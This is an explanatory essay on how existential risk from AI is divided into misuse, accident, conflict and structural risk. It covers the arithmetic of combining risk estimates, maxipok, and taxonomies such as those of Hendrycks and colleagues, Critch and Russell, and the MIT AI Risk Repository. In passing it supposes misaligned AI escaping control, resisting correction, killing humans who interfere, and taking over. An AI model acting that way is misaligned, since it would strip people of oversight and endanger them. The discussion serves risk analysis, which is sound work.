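# Can existential risk from AI be divided into separate problems such as misuse, accidents and conflict?

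## What does it mean to divide existential risk from AI into parts?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, and those who try to estimate or reduce it usually begin by dividing it into kinds of catastrophe, the steps that lead to one, or the safeguards that would have to fail. This division can determine who works on what, and forecasters add or multiply their estimates for the parts. Whether they are right to do so depends on how the parts are related.

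The definition deliberately covers more than extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four classes of existential risk. In the first, humanity dies out early. In the second, it survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest control over nature it could feasibly attain. In the third, it reaches maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair. In the fourth, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live very badly. That would be about as bad as extinction, even though humanity would survive. The wider definition matters for AI in particular because an AI takeover (AI systems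 gaining control over humanity against its will) could leave many people alive.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes in a similar way, by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form. These are all classes of outcome, and they give little guidance on prevention because very different causes can lead to the same outcome. To think about prevention, most writers on AI divide the risk by cause instead.

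### Misuse, accident, conflict and structure

The best-known division by cause is between misuse and accidents. *Misuse* is harm that a person or group intentionally causes with an AI system, for example by using a drone that finds its own target and carries a bomb. An *accident* is harm that an AI system causes without its developers or users intending it, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) give both examples in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They described this division as the prevailing approach in the field and thought it left out a great deal.

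Accidents in this sense include harm from misalignment, which is a mismatch between what an AI system aims at and what a specified person or group wants. A takeover by a misaligned system therefore counts as an accident, even if the system acts deliberately. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 classification by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, uses "accident" more narrowly, for unintended harm that people had foreseen as a possibility. It classifies the case of an AI agent that kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives as "unseen" risk, a separate category.

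*Conflict* is war or coercion between states, groups or AI systems, as distinct from peaceful competition. For example, two armies that both rely on AI-directed weapons might fight a war that escalates to a nuclear exchange. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the people who fight such a war intend harm, but mostly as a means to something else.

*Structural risk* arises from incentives and the interaction of many actors, with no single culprit or malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to retaliate after a first strike. AI that could track a state's submarines and missiles would put that ability in doubt, and even a state with purely defensive motives would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. Every system involved might work as designed, and the fighting need not involve AI at all. In such cases,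 they suggest, it is more useful to ask what conditions made conflict so likely than what event triggered it.

The deterrence example ends in a war, so it would also fit under conflict. Writers disagree about whether such overlaps make the categories unsound, and they also use different categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the risks into misuse, misalignment and "systemic" risk. It lists accidents, competitive pressure and coordination failures as "risk amplifiers", which make every category more likely and more severe. An earlier version of the same text, *Risk Decomposition*, from CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety), separates cause from severity. In it, any of the three causes can lead to a catastrophe of any size, up to an existential one.

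### Cause, step and layer

A breakdown *by cause* lists alternative ways a catastrophe could happen. Misuse, an accident or a war could each bring one about on its own.

A breakdown *by step* lists what must happen for a single kind of catastrophe to occur. For an AI takeover, the steps might be that a company builds a system capable of taking over, the system is misaligned, it acts on its aims, and people fail to stop it. Each step presupposes the ones before it, and if any step doesn't happen, there is no takeover.

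A breakdown *by layer of protection* sorts risks by how they get past each layer of defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues name three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing recovery. Each risk is classified once for each layer. If terrorists release an engineered virus, for example, the origin is malicious, the virus spreads by cascading from person to person, and it reaches everyone because people carry it with them.

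Their two nuclear cases show why the extra sorting is useful. In one, a faulty warning system sets off a nuclear war, and the resulting nuclear winter makes the planet uninhabitable and ends humanity. In the other, a conventional war escalates into a nuclear one, some people survive, but civilization never recovers, and a later, avoidable disaster kills the survivors. Better warning systems would help a good deal with the first case and much less with the second, while a plan for rebuilding industry would matter mainly in the second. A single category for "nuclear war" would hide this difference. They add that the borders between their layers are not sharp, since one activity may help at several.

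### The arithmetic of "and" and "or"

Steps and layers call for one formula, causes for another. Where two things must both happen, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened. Suppose the chance that a company trains a misaligned system (A) is 20 per cent, and the chance that such a system escapes its operators' control (B given A) is 50 per cent. The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent.

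Multiplying the probability of A by the plain probability of B gives the probability of both only if A and B are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Suppose that an aligned system would also escape control 5 per cent of the time. The overall chance of an escape is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14 per cent. Multiplying 20 per cent by 14 per cent gives 2.8 per cent, which is less than a third of the right answer, 10 per cent.

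Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the same rule to their layers. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g is the chance that it gets past response if prevention has failed, and e is the chance that it gets past resilience if both prevention and response have failed.

Where either of two things would be enough, the rule is

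P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction is there because plain addition counts the cases in which both happen twice. Let misuse and accident each have a 10 per cent chance of producing a disaster. If they are independent, both happen 1 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one is 19 per cent. If they can never occur together it is 20 per cent, and if they always occur together it is 10. (Humanity can go extinct only once, so A and B are best read as failures, each of which would be enough to cause the extinction, rather than as two extinctions.)

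In a *conjunctive model*, an outcome occurs only if every listed condition holds, so it is no more probable than the least likely condition. In a *disjunctive model*, any one condition is enough, so the outcome is at least as probable as the most likely condition. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an example of each from the debate about AI. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions together, whereas the AI researcher Nate Soares lists several conditions, any one of which could bring about catastrophe.

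Conjunctive and disjunctive models can give the same probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the steps before, its probability is about 26 per cent. The probability is also about 26 per cent if any one of six independent dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance, is enough to cause it. The form can also change with the outcome being forecast. If a good future requires avoiding both misuse and accidents, and the chance of avoiding each is an independent 90 per cent, then the good future is conjunctive, with a probability of 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), and the catastrophe is disjunctive, with a probability of 19 per cent.

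Both forms are simplifications, as the Forum entry says, and one model can combine them. The two-step escape above has a probability of 10 per cent. Including misuse as an independent alternative, also with a probability of 10 per cent, gives a model of the form "A and B, or C", with a total of 19 per cent again.

### Three senses of "separable"

The formulas work for any set of events, whether or not the events depend on each other, as long as they use the right conditional probabilities. People usually hope that dividing a risk will also let them think about one part without thinking about the rest, which can mean at least three things.

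Parts are *separable in classification* if every catastrophe falls into exactly one of them. They are *separable in probability* if the chance of failure in one part does not depend on what happens in the others. They are *separable in practice* if work on one part neither worsens another part nor changes the value of working on that other part.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an aviation disaster that passes the first test but fails the second. A terrorist attack closed one airport, and the rerouted planes crowded another, where the usual separation between taxiing and take-off broke down. Two planes collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history. The attack and the collision are easy to tell apart, but the collision would not have happened without the attack.

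An invented case shows how much the senses of "divide" can differ. Two companies each own a powerful AI model. Thieves may steal the first company's model and use it to make a pathogen, which would be misuse. The second company's model may be misaligned and escape control, which would be an accident. The two events are clearly different by definition, and each has a 10 per cent chance of happening.

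Suppose instead that the two disasters share a cause, a race between the companies, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening. If the companies race, both skimp on safety, and each disaster has an 18 per cent chance; if they do not, each has a 2 per cent chance. Each disaster still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of both rises from 1 per cent to 1.64 per cent. Anyone who learns of the theft should raise the estimate for the escape from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent, because the theft is evidence of a race. The chance of at least one disaster falls only slightly, from 19 per cent to 18.4 per cent. When probabilities are small, a shared cause tends to introduce little error into a sum but can introduce a lot into a product, so the failure of independence matters more for breakdowns by step than for breakdowns by cause.

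Without the race, the two disasters are again independent. Suppose the government, worried about theft, bars outsiders from all advanced models. The chance of misuse falls from 10 per cent to 4. But outside researchers had been finding faults in the second company's model, and without them the chance of an accident rises from 10 per cent to 16. The disasters remain independent under the new rule, so the chance of at least one rises slightly, from 19 per cent to 19.4, even though the rule more than halved the chance of misuse. A forecaster who looked only for correlations between thefts and escapes, with the rule held fixed, would have found none and might have concluded that the two problems were unrelated.

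In practice, a single measure can both raise and lower risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment but might also happen to hamper people who mean harm. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such interactions.

If two risks are separable only when progress on one never changes the value of work on the other, hardly any risks are separable in practice. Suppose misuse and accidents are independent, and no remedy for one affects the other. If the chance of an accident is 10 per cent, reducing the chance of misuse by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.9 of a point. Once the accident problem is solved, the same reduction lowers the total by a full point, so progress on accidents has made work on misuse slightly more valuable. Since almost nothing passes this strict test, it is more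 useful to ask how strongly the risks are linked.

### Nearly decomposable systems

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) provides terms for cases between the extremes. Simon called a system *decomposable* if each part behaves as though the others were not there, as the molecules of a very thin gas almost do. In a *nearly decomposable* system, the links between parts are weak but not negligible, while the links within each part are strong. As a result, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only "in an aggregate way".

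Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies between cubicles. After several hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. Between those two stages, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures. Simon also represents the building as a table showing the rate of heat flow between each pair of cubicles. When the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or below a chosen limit. The lower the limit, the fewer systems fit this pattern.

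If misuse, accident and conflict were largely separate problems, specialists could work on one of them for some time without following the others in detail. Someone working on alignment would need to know roughly how tense relations between the great powers were, but wouldn't need to track troop movements.

There are reasons to doubt that the parts of AI risk are so well separated. Simon made an exception when he applied the idea to the economy, because consumption has strong links to most other sectors. Competition between developers may have similarly strong links to most other parts of AI risk, and Grey and Segerie's amplifiers are in effect a list of such exceptions. An organization can also belong to several parts at once. *Complex systems* (2011), a commentary on Simon, gives the example of a business lobby that influences both a government's policies and a healthcare company's strategy.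 Similarly, an AI company owns the model that thieves want, trains the system that may be misaligned, and competes with other developers. Another commentary, which shares Simon's title, *The architecture of complexity*, describes the lesser importance of such cross-cutting links as something Simon hoped for.

The time span also matters. Simon's rooms are nearly independent over hours but not at all independent over a week. Similarly, a division into misuse, accident and conflict might work well enough for planning next year's research but mislead a forecaster estimating the total risk for the century.

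## What has to go right for a good long-term future?

Dividing existential risk by cause produces a list of things that could go wrong. Some writers instead ask what would have to go right for the long-term future to be good. Most of their answers are conjunctive models, in which a good future requires every step to go right.

Ord gives one such sequence in *The precipice*. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It then enters what he calls the long reflection, a period for working out which future would be best before doing anything irreversible, such as settling space on a large scale. The last step is to fulfill its potential. The case for waiting is that present values may be badly wrong. Few people today would want medieval values fixed permanently, and later generations may feel the same about ours.

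AI is one of the dangers humanity has to get past in the first phase of this sequence, rather than a phase of its own. Ord still ranks work on alignment as the highest priority in that phase.

### The governance problem

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI governance, gives AI a step to itself. In an essay that he has since marked as no longer endorsed, he breaks down the probability of what he calls a win roughly as follows:

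P(win) = P(survive until powerful AI) × P(powerful AI is aligned) × P(great use).

Each factor has to be read as conditional on the ones before it. His subject is the third, which he calls the governance problem: how to get whoever controls a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) to use it in close to the best possible way.

To show why this might be hard, Stein-Perlman describes a bargain. Human civilization would last on Earth for ten billion years, and almost everyone would have a better life than anyone has had so far, but nobody could ever use resources from outside the solar system. He thinks almost any group of people would accept, but that wiser versions of the same people would probably see accepting as the worst mistake ever made. The bargain gives up all but one of the roughly 10²² star systems in the accessible universe, a figure from *Beyond Existential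 Risk* (2026), a paper by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi. Stein-Perlman therefore counts most futures with aligned AI as existential catastrophes, even though he is nearly certain that they would be wonderful by ordinary human standards.

This conclusion depends on value growing roughly in proportion to the resources put to good use. Someone who thinks one planet of superb lives is close to the best possible outcome can accept the bargain in good conscience.

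Most of the failures Stein-Perlman describes are undramatic. A state that controls the AI might leave the decision to a legislature or a badly chosen panel of experts before anyone has had time to think. It might write a constitution for the AI that mistakenly rules out the best futures, or reach a deadlock and leave the matter unsettled. If several powers have superintelligent AI, each can fail in these ways, and they can also fight, waste their gains on competition, or cause a disaster by bluffing. But he warns that separating these possibilities may hide what they have in common: few people want the best possible use of the universe, so political forces don't push towards it.

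One reader objected that people who think seriously about the distant future usually want to expand into space, and that more people will want to as society grows richer. Stein-Perlman replied that the people who think about the distant future today are unusual, and that a wider public would probably argue about privacy and jobs instead. Both predictions are guesses. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that even people who could expand might not, because a world government might ban distant colonies that it could not control.

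Stein-Perlman's third step succeeds if the controller leaves the choice of how to use the universe to a process that will choose well, even if nobody knows the best use in advance. Ord's long reflection is one candidate for such a process.

### What aligned AI would leave unsolved

Stein-Perlman's middle step treats AI as either aligned or not. An argument presented at a Stanford conference on existential risk in April 2023 distinguishes three things an AI system could be aligned with. The first is task preferences, which means doing what its users ask in the way they like. The second is current human values, and the third is ideal values, the ones people would hold after enough reflection.

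On this argument, companies will mostly build systems aligned with task preferences. They can easily collect examples of good poems and have people rate a model's attempts, and customers will pay to automate such tasks. Collecting training examples for making society just is much harder, and there is less money in it.

A world full of obedient AI systems could still go badly. Someone could retrain a publicly released model to remove its safeguards. Settlers could take wild animals to other planets, where many would suffer from starvation and disease. People could create vast numbers of digital minds (beings that run on computers and may be conscious) without knowing whether they were suffering. AI might help with each of these problems, depending on whether it improves people's ability to solve them more than their ability to make them worse, and on whether its users want to solve them. For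 example, people can use the same system to draft arguments for or against stricter AI regulation.

Soares is much more optimistic and expects a superintelligence aligned with ideal values to secure at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value. The two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of alignment.

The forecast about what companies will build extrapolates from the incentives and systems of 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Even if the forecast is right, task-aligned AI could be a step toward a better outcome. People could use obedient systems to speed up science and make better decisions while they work out their values, and only then decide whether to build an AI that pursues those values without supervision.

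Finnveden (2024), in *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well*, lists work that would be especially valuable if AI transforms society within about ten years. He thinks most of the projects would be valuable even if aligned AI were guaranteed, and some would be especially valuable if misaligned AI were inevitable. His series covers AI that persuades people of false beliefs, the rights of digital minds, and backup plans for misaligned AI. Most of the concerns in the part on governance, published by the research organization Forethought, stem from the possibility that AI makes technology and the economy grow explosively. Finnveden wants someone to make the case that such growth is likely and dangerous, but notes that a persuasive case could also encourage people to race towards it.

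Chi (2024), in *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, argues that if humans keep control, much depends on which humans have it. The processes that put people in power do not seem to select the wisest or most moral, and humanity's record, including factory farming, also gives reason for concern. If humans lose control, the values of the AI that takes over still matter. For instance, an AI whose preferences are easy to satisfy might get along better with alien civilizations than one with very demanding preferences. Chi's best guess, which the essay describes as unstable, is that influencing AI outside human control matters less than influencing futures in which humans keep control.

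More recently, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* calls for more work on a similar list of topics, which also includes the concentration of power among humans, the character of AI systems and the governance of space.

### A chain of six conditions

Together these accounts yield a chain of six conditions, although none of the authors sets out all six as a sequence.

| Condition | Where the support comes from |
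|---|---|
| Humanity survives until advanced AI | Stein-Perlman's first factor; Ord's first phase |
| AI systems do not take over | Stein-Perlman's second factor; Ord's first phase |
| Nobody uses AI to cause a catastrophe | The task-preference argument, on retrained models and malicious developers |
| Competition does not end in destructive conflict | Stein-Perlman, on worlds with several powers; the task-preference argument |
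| Humanity survives its other risks afterwards | Ord, for whom risk has to stay low |
| Those who hold the resulting power use it well | Stein-Perlman; Chi; Ord's second and third phases |

The support is uneven. Stein-Perlman, for example, worries little about misuse, because he thinks even kind and generous people in control of a superintelligence would miss the best futures.

Whether each condition is *necessary* for a good long-term future depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If the term means only an existential catastrophe, avoiding one caused by misuse or conflict is necessary by definition. If it also covers a war or an engineered plague that kills a hundred million people, avoiding one is not strictly necessary, because humanity might recover. A forecaster who uses the broader definition to estimate the probabilities but the narrower one to combine them will be too pessimistic.

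The condition about takeover also has an exception, because an AI that seized control against humanity's will might still have decent values. Chi suggests that some traits that lead to good behaviour may be no harder to train than obedience. Developers could try to train good values into their systems in case control fails. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and a system with moral convictions might be harder to correct. Avoiding takeover therefore looks very important for a good future, but not strictly necessary.

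The conditions in the chain do not have a strict order. Misuse and conflict could come before or after AI systems become able to take over. Stein-Perlman puts the use of superintelligence last in his formula, but he expects the ideas and institutions that are powerful just before it arrives to determine most of the outcome. The last condition can also fail decades earlier than its position suggests. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and acquires advanced AI within those twenty years, which makes the regime permanent.

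Ord's ordering has a similar problem. He puts reflection after security, but a measure that provides security, such as a world government, could lock in a society's values before reflection begins.

The fifth condition also affects how much the earlier ones are worth. Suppose that each century after the arrival of advanced AI carries the same chance of extinction, r. Humanity can then expect to complete (1 − r)/r further centuries, which is 9 if r is 10 per cent and 99 if r is 1 per cent. If all centuries are equally valuable, getting safely past the arrival of AI is worth eleven times as much when r is 1 per cent as when it is 10 per cent. *Summary: High risk, low reward* concludes more generally that the case for reducing existential risk is strongest when the risk is low. A permanent reduction changes the calculation because it also raises the value of every later century, which is why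 Ord's security has to last.

Survival is a yes-or-no matter, but it is less clear whether using power well is too. The most developed argument about the shape of the whole chain is about this question.

### Are futures either near-best or near-worthless?

Bostrom has proposed that people who want to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This rule, called *maxipok*, sorts futures into two groups and ignores differences within each. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule would be justified if Dichotomy were true. Dichotomy is the claim that possible futures cluster around two values, one near zero and one very high, with little between them, and that nothing people do can move the future outside those clusters.

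Their main example is a choice about a world government. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce diversity and make some authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilization by 5 per cent at all future times. Maxipok favours the world government. To see what this costs, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action x, compared with a baseline b of doing nothing useful, into two terms:

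change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The first term is the gain from safety, and the second is the gain from a better future. If K is 100 without the world government, the first term is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the world government lowers expected value by 4. It would be better only if it removed more than five percentage points of risk.

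The example and its numbers are invented, so they show that maxipok can go wrong but not how often it does. MacAskill and Assadi then consider what might make Dichotomy true after all.

Perhaps any civilization that survives its dangers will gradually reach a future close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested something similar. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments at all. Great wealth might help, since people run out of selfish uses for money sooner than moral ones. But some selfish desires have no such limit, and people with mistaken moral views might use the universe's resources to build temples.

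One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum summary of the paper, partly defends convergence. The commenter argues that people who want to do whatever is right, without a fixed view of what that is, should come to agree as they share what they know. The commenter concedes that this doesn't work for people who care about particular things. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, more information won't resolve their disagreement.

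Dichotomy might also hold if goodness has an upper limit that is fairly easy to reach. A hundred billion happy people living in peace and freedom may seem to be most of the way there. But MacAskill and Assadi argue that badness does not seem to have a similar limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If so, even a tiny chance of a universe filled with misery would outweigh everything good about survival, and the view could imply that extinction is better. The forum reply that defends convergence also gives a reason to doubt that many future lives would be so bad, which is that beings who preferred death could end their lives. It makes an exception for cases where someone creates suffering in order to make threats. However, in the worst futures, beings might not be free to end their lives.

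The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources are so much better than ordinary good ones, perhaps by a factor of a thousand or more, that any future without them is comparatively worthless. Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests a few extreme peaks. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that the peaks level off. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. The survey is weak support in any case, because a factor of two is far less than a thousand and future minds may be nothing like human ones.

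Another defence of maxipok doesn't rely on Dichotomy. If every change short of catastrophe fades in time, only catastrophes matter in the long run. MacAskill and Assadi reply that *lock-in*, in which civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. AI systems can copy themselves exactly and check later versions against the originals, so they could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Star systems may also be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first division of space could last. The same forum reply questions whether AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because an AI that keeps learning may come to understand the concepts in its goals differently, and its aims would then drift even if their wording stayed the same.

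Other replies defend maxipok as a practical guide. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb at best, and a rule of thumb can still be worth using despite a counterexample if it works better than the alternatives. Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent.

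One commenter proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of the value that would otherwise have been possible. Those lock-ins would therefore be existential catastrophes, and maxipok would again cover most failures to use power well. The proposal fits Bostrom's third class of existential risk, flawed technological maturity, and is close to Stein-Perlman's view. The dispute is therefore partly about how large a loss has to be to count as "drastic", and partly about how many likely futures fall somewhere in the middle.

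The best reason to expect many possible futures of intermediate value is that different groups may divide the universe between them. If one group puts its share to the best possible use and another wastes its own, the future could have a third or two thirds of the value available, depending on who gets what. The forum reply that defends convergence argues instead that, with a vast number of groups, the good and bad territories would average out. Most futures in which humanity survives would then be worth about the same, and the main thing would be to survive until the division.

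The averaging works only if the groups turn out well or badly for largely unrelated reasons. If they all descend from a few founding powers, or all rely on AI systems with similar values, a change in the values of those powers or systems before the division would affect all the groups in the same direction and so raise or lower the average. The last condition in the chain would then be a matter of degree, and people could affect it long before anyone settled space.

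## Do misuse, accidents and conflict cover the ground without overlapping?

The chain of conditions for a good future lists misuse, takeover and destructive conflict as separate things to avoid. Whether every catastrophe falls under exactly one of them depends on how we sort the cases. We can sort by whether anyone intended the harm, by what went wrong immediately before it, or by the incentives that led people to take the risk, and the same event can fall into a different category under each method.

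Misuse and accident seem to cover every case without overlapping, because harm is either intended or not. This division also matched how people were already working. Those worried about misuse drew on biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can do harm as well as good, and discussed measures such as reviewing AI research before publication. Those worried about accidents looked to engineers, who tried to make AI systems easier to understand and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

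Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in 2019 that both groups looked only at the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They compared AI with the European railways before the First World War, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. On one prominent but disputed account, the troop timetables were so tightly interlocked that a state had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a series of defensive decisions into a general war.

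Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of nuclear deterrence and cyber operations follow the same pattern. In cyber operations, many analysts fear that AI will help attackers more than defenders. That would give a state that fears a rival's hackers more reason to break into the rival's networks first, and give both sides more reason to escalate quickly in a crisis. The intrusions are deliberate, but they may lead to a war that neither side wanted. Such a war is hard to classify as misuse, because the motives were defensive, or as an accident, because every system worked.

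Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest recognizing such cases by imagining that one person had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have made the harm much less likely, it makes sense to focus on that person. If the risk would have stayed about the same because somebody else would have done something similar, the cause lies in the situation.

### Is structure a third category?

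Adding structural risk to the list would create an overlap, because incentives also contribute to events that look like ordinary accidents.

In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigations later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched those brakes off. They feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Nobody intended the death, so it counts as an accident if harms are sorted by intention, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it to show how much incentives matter.

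*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, draws the natural conclusion. It treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk. Researchers whose careers depend on publishing may release a model that somebody else then uses to spread misinformation, which is misuse with a structural cause. In other cases there is a structural cause and neither malice nor incompetence, as when capable, well-meaning people hand more and more decisions to AI systems because they can't stay competitive otherwise. (Slow catastrophes of this kind raise problems of their own.)

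On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, but one can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures. Adding "structural" to the list as a third category fills a gap but makes the categories overlap.

Conflict overlaps with misuse and accidents because it is a kind of event, while the other two categories are defined by what people intended. A war can start because a warning system malfunctions, because a government decides to attack with AI-directed weapons, or because two governments frighten each other.

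### Rules for sorting

Later classifications try to improve on earlier ones by stating the rule they use to divide the risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts them by cause into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use has an intentional cause. A race has an environmental or structural cause, since competition can push everyone into unsafe choices that are in nobody's interest. Organizational risks are accidents arising from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that build them. Rogue AIs have an internal cause, which is that people may be unable to control systems more intelligent than themselves.

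The scheme separates two kinds of problem that the older pair grouped under "accident". A company might carelessly leak a dangerous model, or its model might resist control. Better audits and a stronger safety culture would help with the leak, while Hendrycks and colleagues think that controlling rogue AIs needs a larger share of technical work.

The four categories overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues list the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use, but their chapter on rogue AIs also discusses people who build power-seeking systems with malicious intent. They count the theft of a model as an organizational risk, although the thief is presumably malicious. They also call their four causes "proximate", which usually means closest to the harm, but a race is seldom the closest cause. One of their examples falls under three of the categories: a race leads a company to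 spend less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. The overlap matters little for their purpose, which was to list places where people could intervene, because a catastrophe with three causes gives people three chances to prevent it. It would matter more to a forecaster, who could count the same catastrophe more than once by estimating the four risks separately and adding them up.

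Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tried to build a classification that leaves nothing out. They borrowed a method from safety engineering, a tree of yes-or-no questions whose branches together must cover every possibility. The tree starts from the assumption that AI has caused society-wide harm.

1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the AI? If not, the case is one of *diffusion of responsibility*.
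2. Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the harm was *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it was *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, the case is one of *willful indifference*, in which harm is a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit or influence.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is *criminal weaponization*, and if so, *state weaponization*.

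The "flash crash" of 2010 illustrates diffusion of responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The crash had no single creator whose intentions one could examine. Critch and Russell criticize an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that there always is one. They describe their first type, diffusion of responsibility, as a hedge in case the other five leave something out.

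They also concede that a complete classification is easy to make. Sorting catastrophes by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case without overlap, but it would be useless. They consider a classification worth having if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. Theirs does separate harms that a company did not foresee from harms that it foresaw when it went ahead.

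The tree avoids overlap only if each of its questions has a definite answer. But people within a company can disagree about risk. If the safety team expects a substantial risk and management does not, "worse than expected" and "willful indifference" both seem to apply. It can also be unclear whether responsibility is diffuse. If a hundred companies release similar models and the combined effect is a disaster, no company is accountable for the disaster, though each is accountable for its own model.

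The third classification comes from the AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected risks from other people's lists and sorted them by cause, recording separately who caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and when it occurred. They started from Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which Hendrycks and colleagues also cite as the source of their four causes. They made a second classification by kind of harm.

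| Classification | What decides where a case goes | Categories | Where a government's war with autonomous weapons would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Whether the cause is intentional, environmental, accidental or internal | Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs | AI race |
| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable for creating the AI, whether they form one group, and what they expected and intended | Six types, from diffusion of responsibility to state weaponization | State weaponization |
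| Slattery and colleagues | Which entity caused the risk, with what intent, and before or after deployment | Three possible answers to each question, which makes 27 combinations | Human, intentional, after deployment; by kind of harm, "malicious actors and misuse" |

The last column shows where conflict fits in each of the three, none of which treats it as a main category. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss autonomous weapons and automated warfare as products of competition. In Critch and Russell's tree, the classification depends on the intentions of the state that built the weapons. In the Repository's classification by harm, material on war is spread across at least three categories: the development and use of such weapons are under misuse, arms races are under "competitive dynamics", and conflict between AI systems is under "multi-agent risks".

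### What the Repository could not sort

The Repository is the best available evidence on how well such schemes work across many cases. Its first version, in August 2024, held about 770 entries from 43 documents. The fourth version, announced in MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), added nine documents and about 200 entries, bringing the total to 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The number of separate dangers is far smaller, because the documents often describe the same danger in different words, and the database includes both their broad categories and their subcategories as entries.

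Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,480 of the 1,725 entries by cause, or 86 per cent. The other 245 went unsorted more because of how the literature describes risks than because of the limits of classification. The original documents gave too little information about 136 of them. Another 87 did not describe a risk. One of these read "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was the danger. The rest included descriptions too broad to use, such as damage to political and economic institutions.

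Each of the three questions has an "Other" answer. Among the entries that they did sort, the researchers gave this answer to 20 per cent on who caused the risk, 30 per cent on intent and 25 per cent on timing. About 8 per cent were "Other" on all three. The categories don't overlap, but only because a risk that belongs in two of them goes into "Other". For example, an AI system might infringe people's privacy deliberately or by mistake, so the intent for that risk is "Other".

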